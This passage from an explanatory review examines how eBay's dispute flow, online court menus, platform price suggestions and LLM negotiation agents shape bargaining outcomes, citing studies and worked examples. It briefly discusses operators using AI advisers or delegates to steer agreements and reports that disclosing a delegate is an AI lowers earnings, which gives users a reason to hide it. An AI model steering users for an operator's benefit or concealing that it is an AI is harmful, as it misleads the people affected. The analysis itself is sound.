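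Rule's evidence doesn't show that a polite first message makes the rest of the conversation polite, because the worst cases probably produce both the angriest openings and the angriest replies. Rewording the complaint doesn't change what went wrong. The buyer also can't mention anything the menus don't cover. If the camera was for a wedding that has already taken place, for example, a replacement would be useless, and a seller who knew that might make a different offer.

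The seller got the first chance to write freely. Rule reasoned that sellers are more likely to set a friendly tone because they already have the money and need good reviews. But writing first also lets the seller give their version of events before the buyer does and name the first figure, for example by offering $20 as a gesture of goodwill. One of Rule's own lessons from eBay is that sellers have a systematic advantage, because they have more resources and go through the process repeatedly, and that designers should compensate for it. Letting the seller write first adds to that advantage. The buyer's right to a quick decision probably matters more, since it limits what a low offer can achieve, but it only protects buyers who realise they can refuse.

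### Unpaid bids and secret leniency

eBay used a different process when a winning bidder didn't pay. Users called it the "deadbeat bidder" process until Rule's team renamed it "Unpaid Item". The old name was unfair to buyers who had a good reason not to pay, such as a seller raising the shipping charge after the auction closed.

The buyer had seven days to choose one of three replies: I have already paid, I would like to pay now, or I do not want to pay. None suited a buyer who still wanted the camera at the agreed price but refused to pay the extra shipping. The third came closest, but it made that buyer seem to have changed their mind. Del Duca and colleagues describe the third reply as a request to cancel the transaction, which is fairer because it doesn't suggest who was at fault. The buyer and seller could then exchange messages, so the buyer could explain, but only after giving a misleading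 first answer.

The seller could end the discussion at any point and give the buyer a "strike". eBay suspended buyers who received too many strikes in too short a time. A buyer could appeal by filling in a form to explain why the strike was a mistake. What buyers didn't know was that eBay granted every first appeal automatically. First appeals made up 98% of the total, which left only a few thousand a year for staff to read, according to Rule. (Del Duca and colleagues put the number of cases needing a person in the tens of thousands.)

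This secrecy could affect what people agreed to before any strike. Suppose the seller adds $15 to the shipping. A buyer who fears a strike may pay it, while one who knows that eBay removes the first strike on request can refuse at almost no risk. eBay had a practical reason to keep the rule secret, since publishing it would have let everyone abandon one auction without penalty. The leniency helped buyers who appealed, but because it was hidden, they wrote explanations that nobody would read, and the threat of a strike remained effective against buyers who gave in.

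### The ceiling on remedies

eBay's guarantee limits a buyer's recovery to the purchase price and original shipping. Del Duca and colleagues illustrate this with a phone whose faulty battery starts a fire, damaging the buyer's home and burning the buyer's family. Through eBay, the buyer can recover only what the phone cost. Anything more requires a claim elsewhere, such as in court.

Suppose the invented dispute began with a £2,000 heater that damaged the claimant's workshop. The most eBay could award is about £2,000, below the settlement range of £5,000 to £8,000. The two could still agree on £6,500 in their messages, but nothing in the process would suggest such a figure. A payer who sees £2,000 treated as full compensation may no longer be willing to pay £8,000, and a claimant might take the refund without realising that the law could allow more.

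The cap makes decisions quick and cheap because nobody has to assess the damage to a workshop. Most buyers of a $100 item probably lose no more than its price. Del Duca and colleagues add that, in eBay's experience, this much protection is enough to reassure most buyers. Their confidence doesn't show what happened to the few with larger losses. A cap seems reasonable for a free service as long as those few learn, before they accept a refund, that they may be able to claim the rest elsewhere.

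### What eBay measured

Rule thought the design kept people civil, made up for sellers' advantages and gave users the quick result they wanted. The best evidence concerns speed. *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2012) describes a comparison of several hundred thousand buyers' accounts. For each account, analysts divided spending in the three months after a given month by spending in the three months before it. The ratio was about 108% for buyers who filed no dispute in that month and 114% for those who did. At those ratios, $300 of spending beforehand corresponds to about $324 afterwards for buyers who filed no dispute and $342 for those who did.

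Buyers who reached an amicable agreement had the highest ratio, about 117%, compared with 114% for those who won a decision. Even buyers who lost increased their spending more than buyers who had no dispute. The only exceptions were people whose cases took longer than six weeks, who made up less than 1% of the accounts. In response, some executives sarcastically suggested that eBay give every new customer a dispute.

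Rule attributes the increase to people trusting a marketplace more once they have seen it handle a problem. But disputes weren't assigned at random, and the people who filed them may have been spending more over time anyway. The increase was largest among buyers filing their first dispute, which fits Rule's explanation but could also be because many of them were newer customers still getting used to the site.

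The study also shows that Rule had to justify the system to executives in dollars, and that eBay knew how much profit it made when buyers spent more. If buyers come back even after losing a dispute, eBay can learn from their spending whether it decided quickly, but it learns much less about whether it decided correctly.

eBay also measured the effect of clearer terms. Many disputes were about who should pay the postage on a return, so Rule's team had the listing form changed to make sellers state their return terms in more detail, and displayed those terms more prominently to buyers. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the following quarter. This is a before-and-after comparison, so the season or other changes may have contributed, but it is plausible that people argue less about terms they saw before paying. The change also gave later disputes a clearer default, since the seller's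 stated terms applied unless someone agreed otherwise.

None of this shows how the menus or composed messages affected settlements. Rule's team watched people use prototypes, hoping they would click on the right link. Such tests can show whether people understand a screen, but not whether a different screen would have got them a better deal. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned eBay users to, say, a composed message or an open text box and compared their refunds.

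Without one, critics can reasonably object that a company with its own commercial interests decided which remedies people would consider and who could speak freely. The law professor David Allen Larson, whom Sela quotes, asked more generally who determines the options a program presents, and whether the program pushes people to settle regardless of what they want. Rule concedes that users rarely saw eBay as impartial. Still, the available evidence doesn't show that eBay designed the flow to keep refunds low, and the buyer's right to a quick decision suggests otherwise. But eBay wrote the options and holds most of the data that could reveal their effect.

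### The flow today

eBay has since changed several of the features Rule described. In the UK, a buyer whose item is missing ticks either "I'd like a refund" or "I'd still like the item" and can then add further information, according to eBay's *Get help with an item that hasn't arrived*. For a return, the buyer picks a reason from a menu and writes a comment, with at least one photograph if the item arrived damaged or faulty (the procedure in eBay's *Return an item for a refund*). Buyers can therefore explain themselves in their own words from the start. The seller still has three business days to respond before the buyer can ask eBay to decide.

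eBay's UK site no longer offers the three fixed replies. Sellers stopped filing cases against buyers who hadn't paid after the change described in eBay's *New cancel function for unpaid items* (2021). eBay now sends the reminders, and from the fifth day the seller can cancel the order, by hand or automatically. This is simpler, but it removes the step where the buyer gave an answer. In Australia the limit is four days, and buyers can appeal against a cancellation on their record "in some circumstances", according to eBay's *Unpaid item policy* (updated July 2026).

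eBay now handles more of the process without any negotiation. On the Australian site, it automatically accepts most returns that fall within the seller's own policy or the guarantee, according to eBay's *How to handle a return request as a seller*. It also answers some complaints about missing items on the seller's behalf, for orders of up to $750 sent with a postage label bought through eBay. The seller doesn't have to pay the refund in those cases, according to eBay's *Help a buyer with an item they didn't receive*.

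Where people still bargain, the rules can favour one side. An Australian seller can offer a partial refund only once, and the buyer can accept or reject it. Suppose a $100 camera arrives scratched. The buyer thinks it is now worth $70. The seller could resell it for $50 but would have to pay $10 for return postage.

- If the buyer returns the camera, the buyer gets $100 back. Keeping it is better for the buyer if the partial refund is more than $30.
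- A return costs the seller $100 + $10 − $50 = $60. A partial refund is better for the seller if it is less than $60.

Any offer between $30 and $60 suits both the buyer and the seller. A seller who guesses the buyer's minimum well can offer $32 and keep $28 of the $30 surplus. If the seller guesses too low and the buyer returns the camera, the seller loses that gain, which is some reason to offer more. The two can also exchange messages, but the form has no place for a counteroffer.

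eBay also gives sellers reasons to settle quickly. On its UK site, eBay promises to refund the seller's fee on the sale if the seller resolves the problem within three business days. And when an item comes back used or damaged, the Australian guidelines suggest how much an eligible seller should deduct from the refund: 5–10% for an item in good condition, 15–30% for fair and 35–50% for poor. These ranges may prevent arbitrary deductions. They are also anchors, and the seller is the one who chooses the figure.

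### When courts adopt the design

Courts have begun to build similar systems for people without lawyers. Sela names eBay's Resolution Center as a leading example of the systems that inspired them, but argues that courts that copy its methods should not also copy its aims. A commercial designer usually wants users to take a particular action, such as spending more, while a court should help people make informed decisions in their own interests without favouring either side. A litigant whose claim doesn't fit the court's menus may also have nowhere else to take it, whereas a buyer whose loss doesn't fit eBay's menus can still go to court.

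British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, uses a menu that might mislead claimants. The menu, part of the opening questions, is a grid of tiles that each name a type of problem. Sela suggests that a business whose customer hasn't paid might click on "loans and debts", near the centre, although "buying and selling goods and services" would be more accurate. The business would then get information about the wrong kind of claim.

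The evidence for this pull towards the centre comes from an experiment by Elena Reutskaja and colleagues in which people chose snacks from a screen under time pressure. In a three-by-three grid, they were 60% more likely to choose the snack in the middle. They chose their favourite 91% of the time when it was in the middle, but found it only about 30% of the time when their least favourite was there. The effect is probably smaller in a court, because people filing a claim have more time and more reason to think, but nobody knows how much smaller.

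Sela's review also covers sliders and defaults. A slider's two ends and its starting position can all act as anchors. If the claimant in the invented dispute had to enter a settlement figure on a slider from £0 to £10,000, starting it at £3,000 instead of £7,000 might lower the demand. Courts can set defaults through their procedures as well as on screen. In 2019 the head of the courts service for England and Wales reported growing support among judges for opt-out mediation in smaller claims, and expected more cases to settle as a result.

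Making a court's website easier to use may not solve the problem, because people who move quickly through simple screens may think less about each choice. On one screen in the English money claims service, where the Smartsettle case arose, defendants saw three responses in bold black type, with the explanations in light grey. Sela worries that some would read only the bold text.

Making text harder to read is not a proven way to get people to think more carefully. In one experiment, 90% of people who read trick questions in a clear font got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a faint, small font, apparently because the effort made them think harder. But a later analysis of seventeen studies found no such improvement in reasoning. A court that made its text harder to read because of the first result might only have slowed people down.

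*Using ODR Platforms to Level the Playing Field* (2023), a chapter on online dispute resolution (ODR) in American courts, defends these systems against the charge that designers can use them to limit people's choices and get them to comply. It argues that critics compare the worst online systems with an ideal court, even though many people with small claims get a rushed hearing or never turn up. With online systems, far fewer people lose just because they didn't respond. The chapter also says that early versions of Matterhorn, a platform Michigan courts began adopting in 2014, invited people to tell the court anything else they thought relevant. Courts can therefore use menus and still give people an open text box, which eBay once didn't.

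The comparison with real courts is fair, and a slightly biased menu is a minor drawback for someone who would otherwise lose by not responding. The chapter's claim that online procedures are almost always optional is weaker, since Sela describes a mandatory one for small claims in West Valley City, Utah. Even if every menu is better than a courthouse, some menus can be better than others. People can feel fairly treated without knowing what they would have chosen on a different screen. In a 2018 survey by the British Columbia tribunal, 81% of respondents felt that they had been treated fairly, but nearly a third said the process was not easy to understand or use.

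Sela proposes randomly assigning litigants to different versions of a screen, then comparing which remedies they seek, whether they settle, who proposed the terms and how many give up. As of 2019, Sela knew of no online court that had tested its design this way. One objection is that a court should treat similar litigants alike. Sela replies that such a trial is easier to justify when experts don't know which version is better, the risks are minimal and litigants stand to benefit from the results. Courts that still object could record each change to their screens and compare cases from before and after it, though other changes made at the same time could distort the result.

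## Suggested prices and opening offers in online marketplaces

Jessica Fong, Puneet Manchanda and Yu Song worked with a selling platform to run the kind of randomised trial that Sela proposed for courts, but with suggested prices instead of screens. *How Effective is Suggested Pricing?*, which Fong listed as a working paper in October 2024, describes the experiment.

Whether a seller saw a suggested price was random, and so was the amount suggested. Changing the suggestion by 30% moved listing prices by 5% in the same direction. That gives an anchoring index (the change in the average outcome divided by the change in the suggested figure) of about one sixth. For a phone that would otherwise be listed at £500, raising the suggestion from £500 to £650 would add about £25 to the listing price.

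An average of one sixth could mean that most sellers moved a little, or that one in six copied the figure and the rest ignored it. Either way, the effect was stronger for new sellers and for items that weren't new, where people know least about the right price. Sellers can check the price of a new phone in the shops, but not the price of one with a cracked corner. Higbee, who studied how sellers learn on an auction platform, also found signs that newcomers respond more strongly to new information.

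Chance helped set the figures in this experiment, yet they still moved prices. Newcomers can reasonably rely on a platform that has handled thousands of sales, so an operator that wanted to push prices up or down would have the most influence over the sellers least able to notice.

### Why it matters that chance set the figure

Suppose a platform finds that sellers who use its price tool ask £420 for their phones on average, while other sellers ask £480. The tool may have lowered their prices, or people with older phones may be more likely to use it. Giving the tool to a random half of sellers would rule out the second explanation, but it wouldn't show how asking prices would change if the platform raised every estimate by 10%. To learn that, the platform would have to randomly assign sellers to see either the original estimate or the higher one, so that the two groups have a similar mix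 of phones and differ only in the estimate they see.

In *Spillovers and Adjustments under Information and Search Frictions*, Hasanain, Nakamura and Tariq (2024) report an experiment on PakWheels, a Pakistani site for used cars. They randomised which sellers privately saw a machine-learning estimate of what their car would sell for, without altering the estimates. Pakistan has no public database of sale prices, so sellers had little else to go on. Compared with car models for which nobody saw an estimate, the gap between asking price and estimate was about 11% smaller among sellers who saw one and about 7% smaller among sellers of the same models who didn't. A survey found no change in the second group's beliefs about prices, so Hasanain and colleagues think the estimates affected these sellers indirectly, through their competitors' advertised prices.

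These results are less certain than they look from the headline figures. Sellers who saw the estimate narrowed the gap by about 11% when half the sellers of a model could see it, but by only 3% when 90% could, and that smaller effect could easily be chance.

Sellers who received the estimate were no more likely to sell than sellers of untouched models, and sale prices showed no clear change. Asking prices and sale prices on the site often differed a lot, so haggling may have cancelled some of the movement in asking prices. The index of one sixth likewise describes how far a suggestion moves the listing price, not the price that buyer and seller agree on.

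### Price suggestions from a language model

Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, now uses a language model to suggest listing prices. According to *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025), the software first finds similar items that sellers listed in the previous 90 days and that drew many clicks. The model compares their descriptions with the new item's and works out a price. If the price is too uncertain, the software withholds the suggestion. Otherwise, the seller can accept it with one click or change it.

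The model's main advantage is that it can use details that sellers describe in their own words. Xianyu's earlier system suggested $870 for a 256 GB iPhone 16 regardless of the battery's condition. The new one suggested $840 when the battery was at 95% of its original health, $780 at 70% and $653 when it was dead. Someone selling a phone with a dead battery would do well to follow the lower suggestion.

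In a ten-day test, each system served 20% of the site's traffic. The share of sellers who posted the suggested price unchanged rose from 6% with the old system to 17% with the new one. The share of suggestions within 20% of the seller's final price rose from 40% to 72%, and the total value of sales rose by 0.7%.

Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by how close the suggestion is to the seller's price. But these sellers saw the suggestion before they chose a price, so some of that closeness may come from the suggestion's influence. In an offline test on 72,561 listings, the new model came within 20% of the seller's price for 55% of items, against 37% for the old system, an improvement of 18 percentage points. When sellers could see the suggestions, the improvement was 32 points. Influence might explain the difference, but so might the fact that the software withholds its least certain suggestions.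 Xianyu could separate the two effects by raising or lowering a few suggestions at random, as Fong and colleagues did.

The model also learned from asking prices, which may be higher than the prices buyers paid. If inexperienced sellers tend to ask too much, it will learn to suggest too much. When sellers list items at the suggested prices, those listings can inform further suggestions for the next 90 days. The requirement that comparable items attract clicks probably limits this, since buyers are less likely to click on obviously overpriced items, but it wouldn't catch a small markup that the operator applied to everything.

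### From an opening offer to a deal

When buyers can bargain, the listing price is the seller's opening offer. eBay has let buyers bargain since 2005 through its Best Offer feature. A buyer can pay the listed price or offer less, and the seller has 48 hours to accept, decline or counter an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, released records of more than 88 million Best Offer listings. Over 25 million led to bargaining, in which each side could make up to three offers.

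*Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023) used 26 million eBay negotiations to work out how low a buyer should open. The sale price rose linearly with the buyer's first offer. The risk of impasse followed a more complex curve, so the same cut in an offer can be far riskier at some points than at others. The best opening offer averaged 80% of the listing price but ranged from 33% to 95%, depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minded losing the deal.

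The study also led to a website that recommends opening offers, which is itself a negotiation aid. Its advice varies with the buyer's attitude to risk, because the best offer for someone who wants a bargain differs from the best offer for someone who needs the item soon. A marketplace that gave such advice would have to decide what to assume about buyers who didn't state a preference. If it earned money only when a sale went through, it would have a reason to assume they were cautious and suggest higher offers.

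Nobody assigned the offers in these records at random, so the straight line does not prove that a low offer causes a low price. Suppose two similar phones are both worth about £450. One seller asks £600, receives an offer of £400 and settles for £450. The other asks £460, receives an offer of £430 and settles for £445. As shares of the listing price, the first phone had a lower offer (67% against 93%) and a lower sale price (75% against 97%). Both shares were lower because the first seller asked too much, but anchoring by the buyer would produce the same pattern. The laboratory experiments on first offers make it likely that some of the effect on eBay is real, but they do not show how much.

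In *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) acted as buyers and sent 3,586 offers to 200 eBay sellers of trading cards, setting the offers more or less at random between 10% and 90% of the listing price. The sellers accepted 1,550, rejected 644 and countered the other 1,392. They accepted higher offers more often, which confirms that a low offer reduces the chance of an immediate deal. However, the experiment was about how long sellers take to respond, and it doesn't show how the opening offer affects the price after haggling. The cards also cost only about $10 to $20.

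In eBay's records, sellers took longer to reject good offers than bad ones, and longer to accept bad offers than good ones. Cotet and colleagues conclude that most sellers weigh offers as they arrive instead of following a plan. A suggested price probably sways sellers more easily when they haven't decided in advance the lowest price they would accept.

### Splitting the difference

The midpoint rule in blind-bidding software has a counterpart in ordinary haggling. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined offers in seven settings, including eBay, sales between used-car dealers, auto-rickshaw fares in India and injury claims against an American insurer. In all seven, offers clustered halfway between the two most recent offers.

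People also accept these halfway offers unusually often. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (Backus and Tadelis, 2020) points out that on eBay, an offer of about 50% is more likely to succeed than a more generous one of 55%. This pattern is hard to explain if sellers care only about money.

Keniston and colleagues suggest that the halfway point between two offers looks fair because of what each side can infer from the other's refusal. Suppose a seller asks £100 and the buyer counters with £50. The seller can infer that the item is worth less than £100 to the buyer. If the seller then turns down £50, the buyer can infer that the seller's minimum is higher than £50. As far as either can tell, the possible settlements range from £50 to £100, and £75 divides that range equally. But the true range may be quite different, since both chose their offers strategically.

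A tool can therefore change which price looks fair by changing an opening offer. Take a bicycle listed at £500:

- If the buyer opens at £300, splitting the difference gives £400.
- If a tool persuades the buyer to open at £200, splitting the difference gives £350.

If the two sides settle halfway, moving the opening offer by £100 moves the final price by £50. The effect is larger if they keep splitting the difference. After an opening offer of £300, the next offers are £400, £350 and £375, eventually approaching £367. After an opening offer of £200, they approach £300, so the £100 difference in opening offers changes the final price by £67. Such long exchanges are rare on eBay, where only about 1% of negotiations reached the limit of three offers per side.

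The same arithmetic applies to the seller's opening price. In the phone example, a suggestion that was £150 higher raised the listing price by £25. Assuming the two sides split the difference, the final price rises by £12.50 if the buyer's offer stays the same. If the buyer always offers 80% of the listing price, the offer rises by £20 and the final price by £22.50. The final price therefore changes by between 8% and 15% of the change in the seller's suggested price.

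Many buyers and sellers don't meet midway between their opening figures. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* rejects the idea that they generally do, and reports what it calls a "buyer bias" instead. So the figure of £50 per £100 applies to people who follow the halfway norm and is not a forecast for the average sale.

The insurance data suggest that people do follow the norm of splitting the difference in settlements. In the invented dispute, if the claimant demands £9,000 and the payer offers £4,000, the halfway figure is £6,500. If the payer had followed software advice to open at £5,000 instead, the halfway figure would have been £7,000. The advice would have cost the payer £500, even though neither side's limit had changed.

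Backus and Tadelis observe that bargainers who expect this behaviour have reason to set extreme starting points. But Keniston and colleagues found that sellers were less likely to propose an even split after an extremely low offer from the buyer. If a low offer fails on eBay, the buyer can still pay the listed price unless someone else has bought the item, whereas a payer whose low offer offends a claimant may end up in court.

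Rounding a suggested price can affect bargaining. On eBay, sellers who listed items at round hundreds received first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers who chose nearby prices, but they were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and Tadelis interpret the round number as a signal that the seller will accept less to make a sale. A tool that rounds £497 to £500 for tidiness might send that signal when the seller doesn't intend it.

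### Whose interest a suggested price serves

Many marketplaces take a commission on each sale. UNSW BusinessThink's *Should online platforms share market data with sellers?* notes that a fixed commission gives a platform a reason to want higher prices. A seller quoted on Ina Steiner's EcommerceBytes blog says eBay nudges sellers towards lower prices because it hosts overpriced items for free and earns nothing until they sell. Both have a point, since the platform's expected commission depends on the price and the chance of a sale. A lower price increases the expected commission if it makes a sale sufficiently more likely.

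This invented example for the bicycle assumes a 10% commission and no haggling. The seller's expected gain over keeping the bicycle, shown in the last two columns, depends on what an unsold bicycle is worth to them.

| Listing price | Chance of sale | Expected commission | Seller's expected revenue | Gain if worth £50 unsold | Gain if worth £200 unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | 60% | £24.00 | £216.00 | £186.00 | £96.00 |
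| £500 | 45% | £22.50 | £202.50 | £180.00 | £112.50 |

The lower price brings in more commission and revenue. It is the better choice for a seller who would otherwise leave the bicycle to rust, but not for one who would happily keep riding it. With these figures, the two prices are equally good for a seller who values the unsold bicycle at £90.

In Fong and colleagues' experiment, lower suggestions raised both the chance of a sale and the seller's revenue. This is good evidence that the platform's and sellers' interests often aligned, and that many sellers had been asking too much. Buyers also gain from lower prices. But revenue doesn't include the value a seller would have got from keeping the item, so the result can't show that every seller who followed a lower suggestion was better off.

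One seller's extra sales might also be taken from other sellers. If a cheaper bicycle sells because the buyer passes over a similar one, the advantage will shrink once every seller gets a lower suggestion. Fong and colleagues ran a second experiment to check this and concluded that their results would probably hold across the whole market.

Developers of these tools have known for some time that making a sale and getting a good price are separate aims. Han, Yin and colleagues (2020) described an earlier system for Xianyu in *Price Suggestion for Online Second-hand Items with Texts and Images*. They acknowledged that they did not know what price would best both maximise the seller's gain and promote the sale. They therefore measured separately how far suggestions fell below a target range for items that had sold, as a sign of what sellers might lose. In the newer system, about 40% of the failures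 that Wang and colleagues examined came from differences in sellers' circumstances, such as whether they needed a quick sale or were content to wait. The tool could ask about this before suggesting a price.

Sellers who can reject a suggested price can account for information the platform lacks. Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan (2021), in *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, studied a sharing-economy marketplace that began setting prices itself. Owners who lost all control over prices made their assets available less often, cancelled bookings or left. Owners who kept some control did so much less, and revenue rose by a similar amount in both groups. Advice that people are free to ignore may therefore give a platform much of what it wants with less harm to its users.

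A platform that advised both sides of a negotiation would face a sharper conflict. eBay lets sellers set a hidden price at which it automatically accepts an offer, and about a fifth of the sellers in Cotet and colleagues' sample did so. Suppose the bicycle's seller asks £500 but sets the hidden price at £420, and a buyer would pay up to £480. If eBay used what it knew to suggest an offer of £420, the buyer would get the whole £60 surplus, while a suggestion of £480 would give it all to the seller. None of these studies reports that eBay has used the hidden prices this way, but neither the buyer nor the seller could tell from the suggestion alone whether it had.

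## A language model as adviser, coach or delegate: an experiment with 243 people

A language model can do more of the bargaining than suggest a price. In the invented dispute, an adviser might recommend that the payer offer £6,000, leaving the payer to send, change or ignore that figure. A coach would comment on an offer the payer had already drafted, say £5,500. A delegate would send the £6,000 offer without asking. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared these roles in an experiment with 243 people, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for all three.

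More people preferred the adviser than either alternative, but groups earned most when they had access to the delegate. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to people filtering the model's suggestions and going back to the kinds of trade they were used to, but the study's data support only part of that explanation.

### The chip game

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed the game for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a comparison of human and model play. Three people each start with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has private values for the other colours, which the software draws at random between $0.10 and $1.00. On each of nine turns, one player offers some chips of one colour for some of another, such as seven red for three green. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept,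 the software picks one at random. At the end, players earn the amount their chips have gained in value.

The size of a trade affects the joint surplus, while the exchange rate affects how the parties split it. Suppose Ann values red chips at $0.90 and Ben values them at $0.30. If Ann swaps one green chip for one of Ben's red ones, Ann gains $0.40 and Ben gains $0.20, a joint surplus of $0.60. Swapping ten for ten creates $6.00, of which Ann gets $4.00. Swapping seven green for ten red also creates $6.00, but Ann gets $5.50. A tool can therefore increase the surplus here by encouraging bigger trades, whereas in the invented dispute it can only change how the parties share it.

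Zhu and colleagues scored each group by dividing its surplus by the largest total it could have reached without leaving anyone worse off. Each of the 81 groups played three games in random order, one with each kind of assistant available. Before every move, each player decided whether to use it. The others couldn't see this choice, although players who had an assistant on their own screen may have guessed that the rest had one too.

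### What people preferred and what groups earned

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Offers made with the AI's help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Group surplus as a share of the maximum | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.621 |
| Offers that led to a trade | 44% | 51% | 48% |
| Joint surplus per trade | $2.94 | $2.82 | $3.20 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no assistant. Those who preferred the adviser often mentioned its effectiveness, and many valued staying in control. Their caution about the delegate was reasonable, because the instructions deliberately omitted how well the model played. In simulations, groups made up only of copies of the model scored 0.595, compared with 0.537 for groups of people without AI.

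That human score of 0.537, which comes from Qian and colleagues' earlier study, was also the baseline for the main results. Access to the delegate raised group surplus by 0.084, or roughly 60 cents per player per game. The p-value was 0.033, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if access made no difference. But Zhu and colleagues compared three assistants with the baseline, and making several comparisons increases the likelihood that at least one will look significant by chance. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The adviser's gain of 0.006 and the coach's of 0.026 could easily be due to chance.

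The baseline is shaky. Zhu and colleagues say they checked that both studies paid the same, $10 plus a bonus, but Qian and colleagues describe a payment of $4 plus the gain from one game. Zhu and colleagues also count 72 baseline groups, but only 24 of Qian and colleagues' groups played with four colours. Those 24 averaged 0.54, which matches the baseline, so the comparison probably rests on them.

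Comparing the assistants with one another avoids this problem, since the same groups had access to all three in random order. Groups scored 0.078 higher with access to the delegate than with access to the adviser. By a rough calculation from the published spread of scores, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty, so access to the delegate probably helped, though by an uncertain amount. These figures describe access rather than use, and players used the delegate for only about half of their offers. A later section explains how to adjust for that.

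### The human filter

When players asked the adviser for an offer, they sent its suggestion unchanged 70.6% of the time and edited it the rest of the time. The coach had less influence. Players changed their draft offer after 30.5% of its comments. When answering someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter". Offers made with AI help involved 12 or 13 chips on average, while people acting alone proposed trades of about 10. When players edited the adviser's suggestions, they made them smaller in 49% of edits and larger in 37%. The delegate's offers reached the other players unedited, and the researchers think this is why its games created more surplus.

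The filter may have social value. Zhu and colleagues argue that modest, even swaps show trustworthiness and help build a relationship, so people who trim a bold suggestion may be giving up money now for cooperation later. That is plausible for colleagues or regular suppliers, but the players in this experiment were anonymous, couldn't chat and had no continuing relationship to protect. The experiment also didn't measure whether small trades made anyone more trusted.

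Edits were also small, removing on average about half a chip from a trade of 12 or 13. Players asked for help with 55% of their offers and left most suggestions unchanged, so about 39% of all offers in the adviser games were the model's own, unaltered, compared with 49% in the delegate games. Players filtered the model's offers mostly by not asking for help, which they also did with the delegate.

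The value of the trades supports the same conclusion. In the adviser games, accepted offers made with AI help created an average joint surplus of $3.20, compared with $2.68 for offers people made alone. Trades in the delegate games also averaged $3.20 overall, so the adviser's suggestions were still valuable when people used them. The larger difference was between the trades people proposed without help, which averaged $3.11 in the delegate games but only $2.68 in the adviser games, and edits to the model's suggestions can't explain that difference.

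Zhu and colleagues report that adviser users accepted 40.3% of incoming offers, while non-users accepted 49.8%. This may explain why the adviser's valuable trades benefited groups so little. They suggest that the model's reasoning made users more demanding, but people chose whether to use the adviser, so the difference may reflect who they were or which turns they found hard.

These percentages probably show instead how often an offer succeeded when its sender had help (40.3%) and when the sender did not (49.8%). The counts behind them cover 729 cases for each assistant, which is the number of offers in 81 nine-turn games. There were twice as many replies, because two players answered each offer. The implied acceptances also add up exactly to the number of completed trades with each assistant, such as 324 in the adviser games.

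If so, the average offer made with the adviser's help created about $1.29 of surplus (40.3% of $3.20), compared with $1.33 for the average offer made alone (49.8% of $2.68). The adviser's bolder offers were worth more when they succeeded, but they failed more often. This would explain the adviser games' poor results without assuming that people spoiled good suggestions. The comparison is still imperfect, because players may have asked for help when a good trade was hard to find.

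An adviser can still be useful to an operator who wants to steer an agreement. People who asked for a suggestion usually sent it unchanged. Sellers on Xianyu, who received suggested prices without asking for them, were much less likely to do so. People who are free to refuse suggestions can still accept most of them. Yang and Nyarko (2026) found in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that pairs adopted 87% of a model's proposed improvements to deals they had already struck, though either side could refuse.

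A delegate removes even this check, because its user sees the move too late to change it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, points out that a firm's delegate directly determines the contract terms through its offers and acceptances. The same gains and mistakes can then recur across many contracts. If an adviser's instructions lead it to recommend £7,000 where £6,000 would do, some payers will notice and lower the figure, but a delegate with the same instructions will offer £7,000 on behalf of every payer.

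### Players who used no AI

The delegate may also have helped people who didn't use it. In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers earned an average of 0.218 of their group's maximum surplus, about 21.6% more than the average of 0.179 in the human baseline. Zhu and colleagues compare the delegate to a market maker, a trader whose offers make it easier for everyone else to trade. A player offered ten chips for ten can gain much more than one offered a single chip.

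The paper's abstract presents this benefit as a finding, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value is 0.054, or 0.16 after correction for multiple tests. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so good bargainers may have been more likely to do without it. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the adviser games included a similar number of valuable AI-assisted trades, yet players who made their own offers in those games earned only 0.162. If AI-assisted offers caused the benefit, players should also have earned more when their opponents used AI for more of their offers, but there was no clear increase.

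The results are evidence against the worry that a capable delegate would exploit people bargaining without help. In the delegate games, players who used the delegate averaged 0.201, slightly less than those who made their own offers. Some trades could still have been very one-sided despite these averages, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that future studies measure how evenly players share the gains.

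These players agreed to trades without knowing that software had proposed them, even if they benefited. Zhu and colleagues hid the AI so that people would judge each offer on its merits. They warn that the benefits might disappear if players knew about the AI, because people might trade more defensively with a machine.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, give some reason to expect this. They asked 2,234 people to divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could reach a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less (£0.73 a round instead of £0.88). When people labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

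Describing the AI as someone's delegate barely changed the gap in earnings, which was £0.15 a round, compared with £0.16 when the AI was described as acting for itself. People who send a delegate might therefore earn less if it discloses that it is an AI. This would give operators and users a reason not to disclose it, even if the other side would want to know. Godazgar and colleagues found the penalty even in deals that all three players accepted, though it could be smaller in the chip game, where both sides can gain from a trade instead of dividing a fixed pot.

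### Short turns, small stakes and newer models

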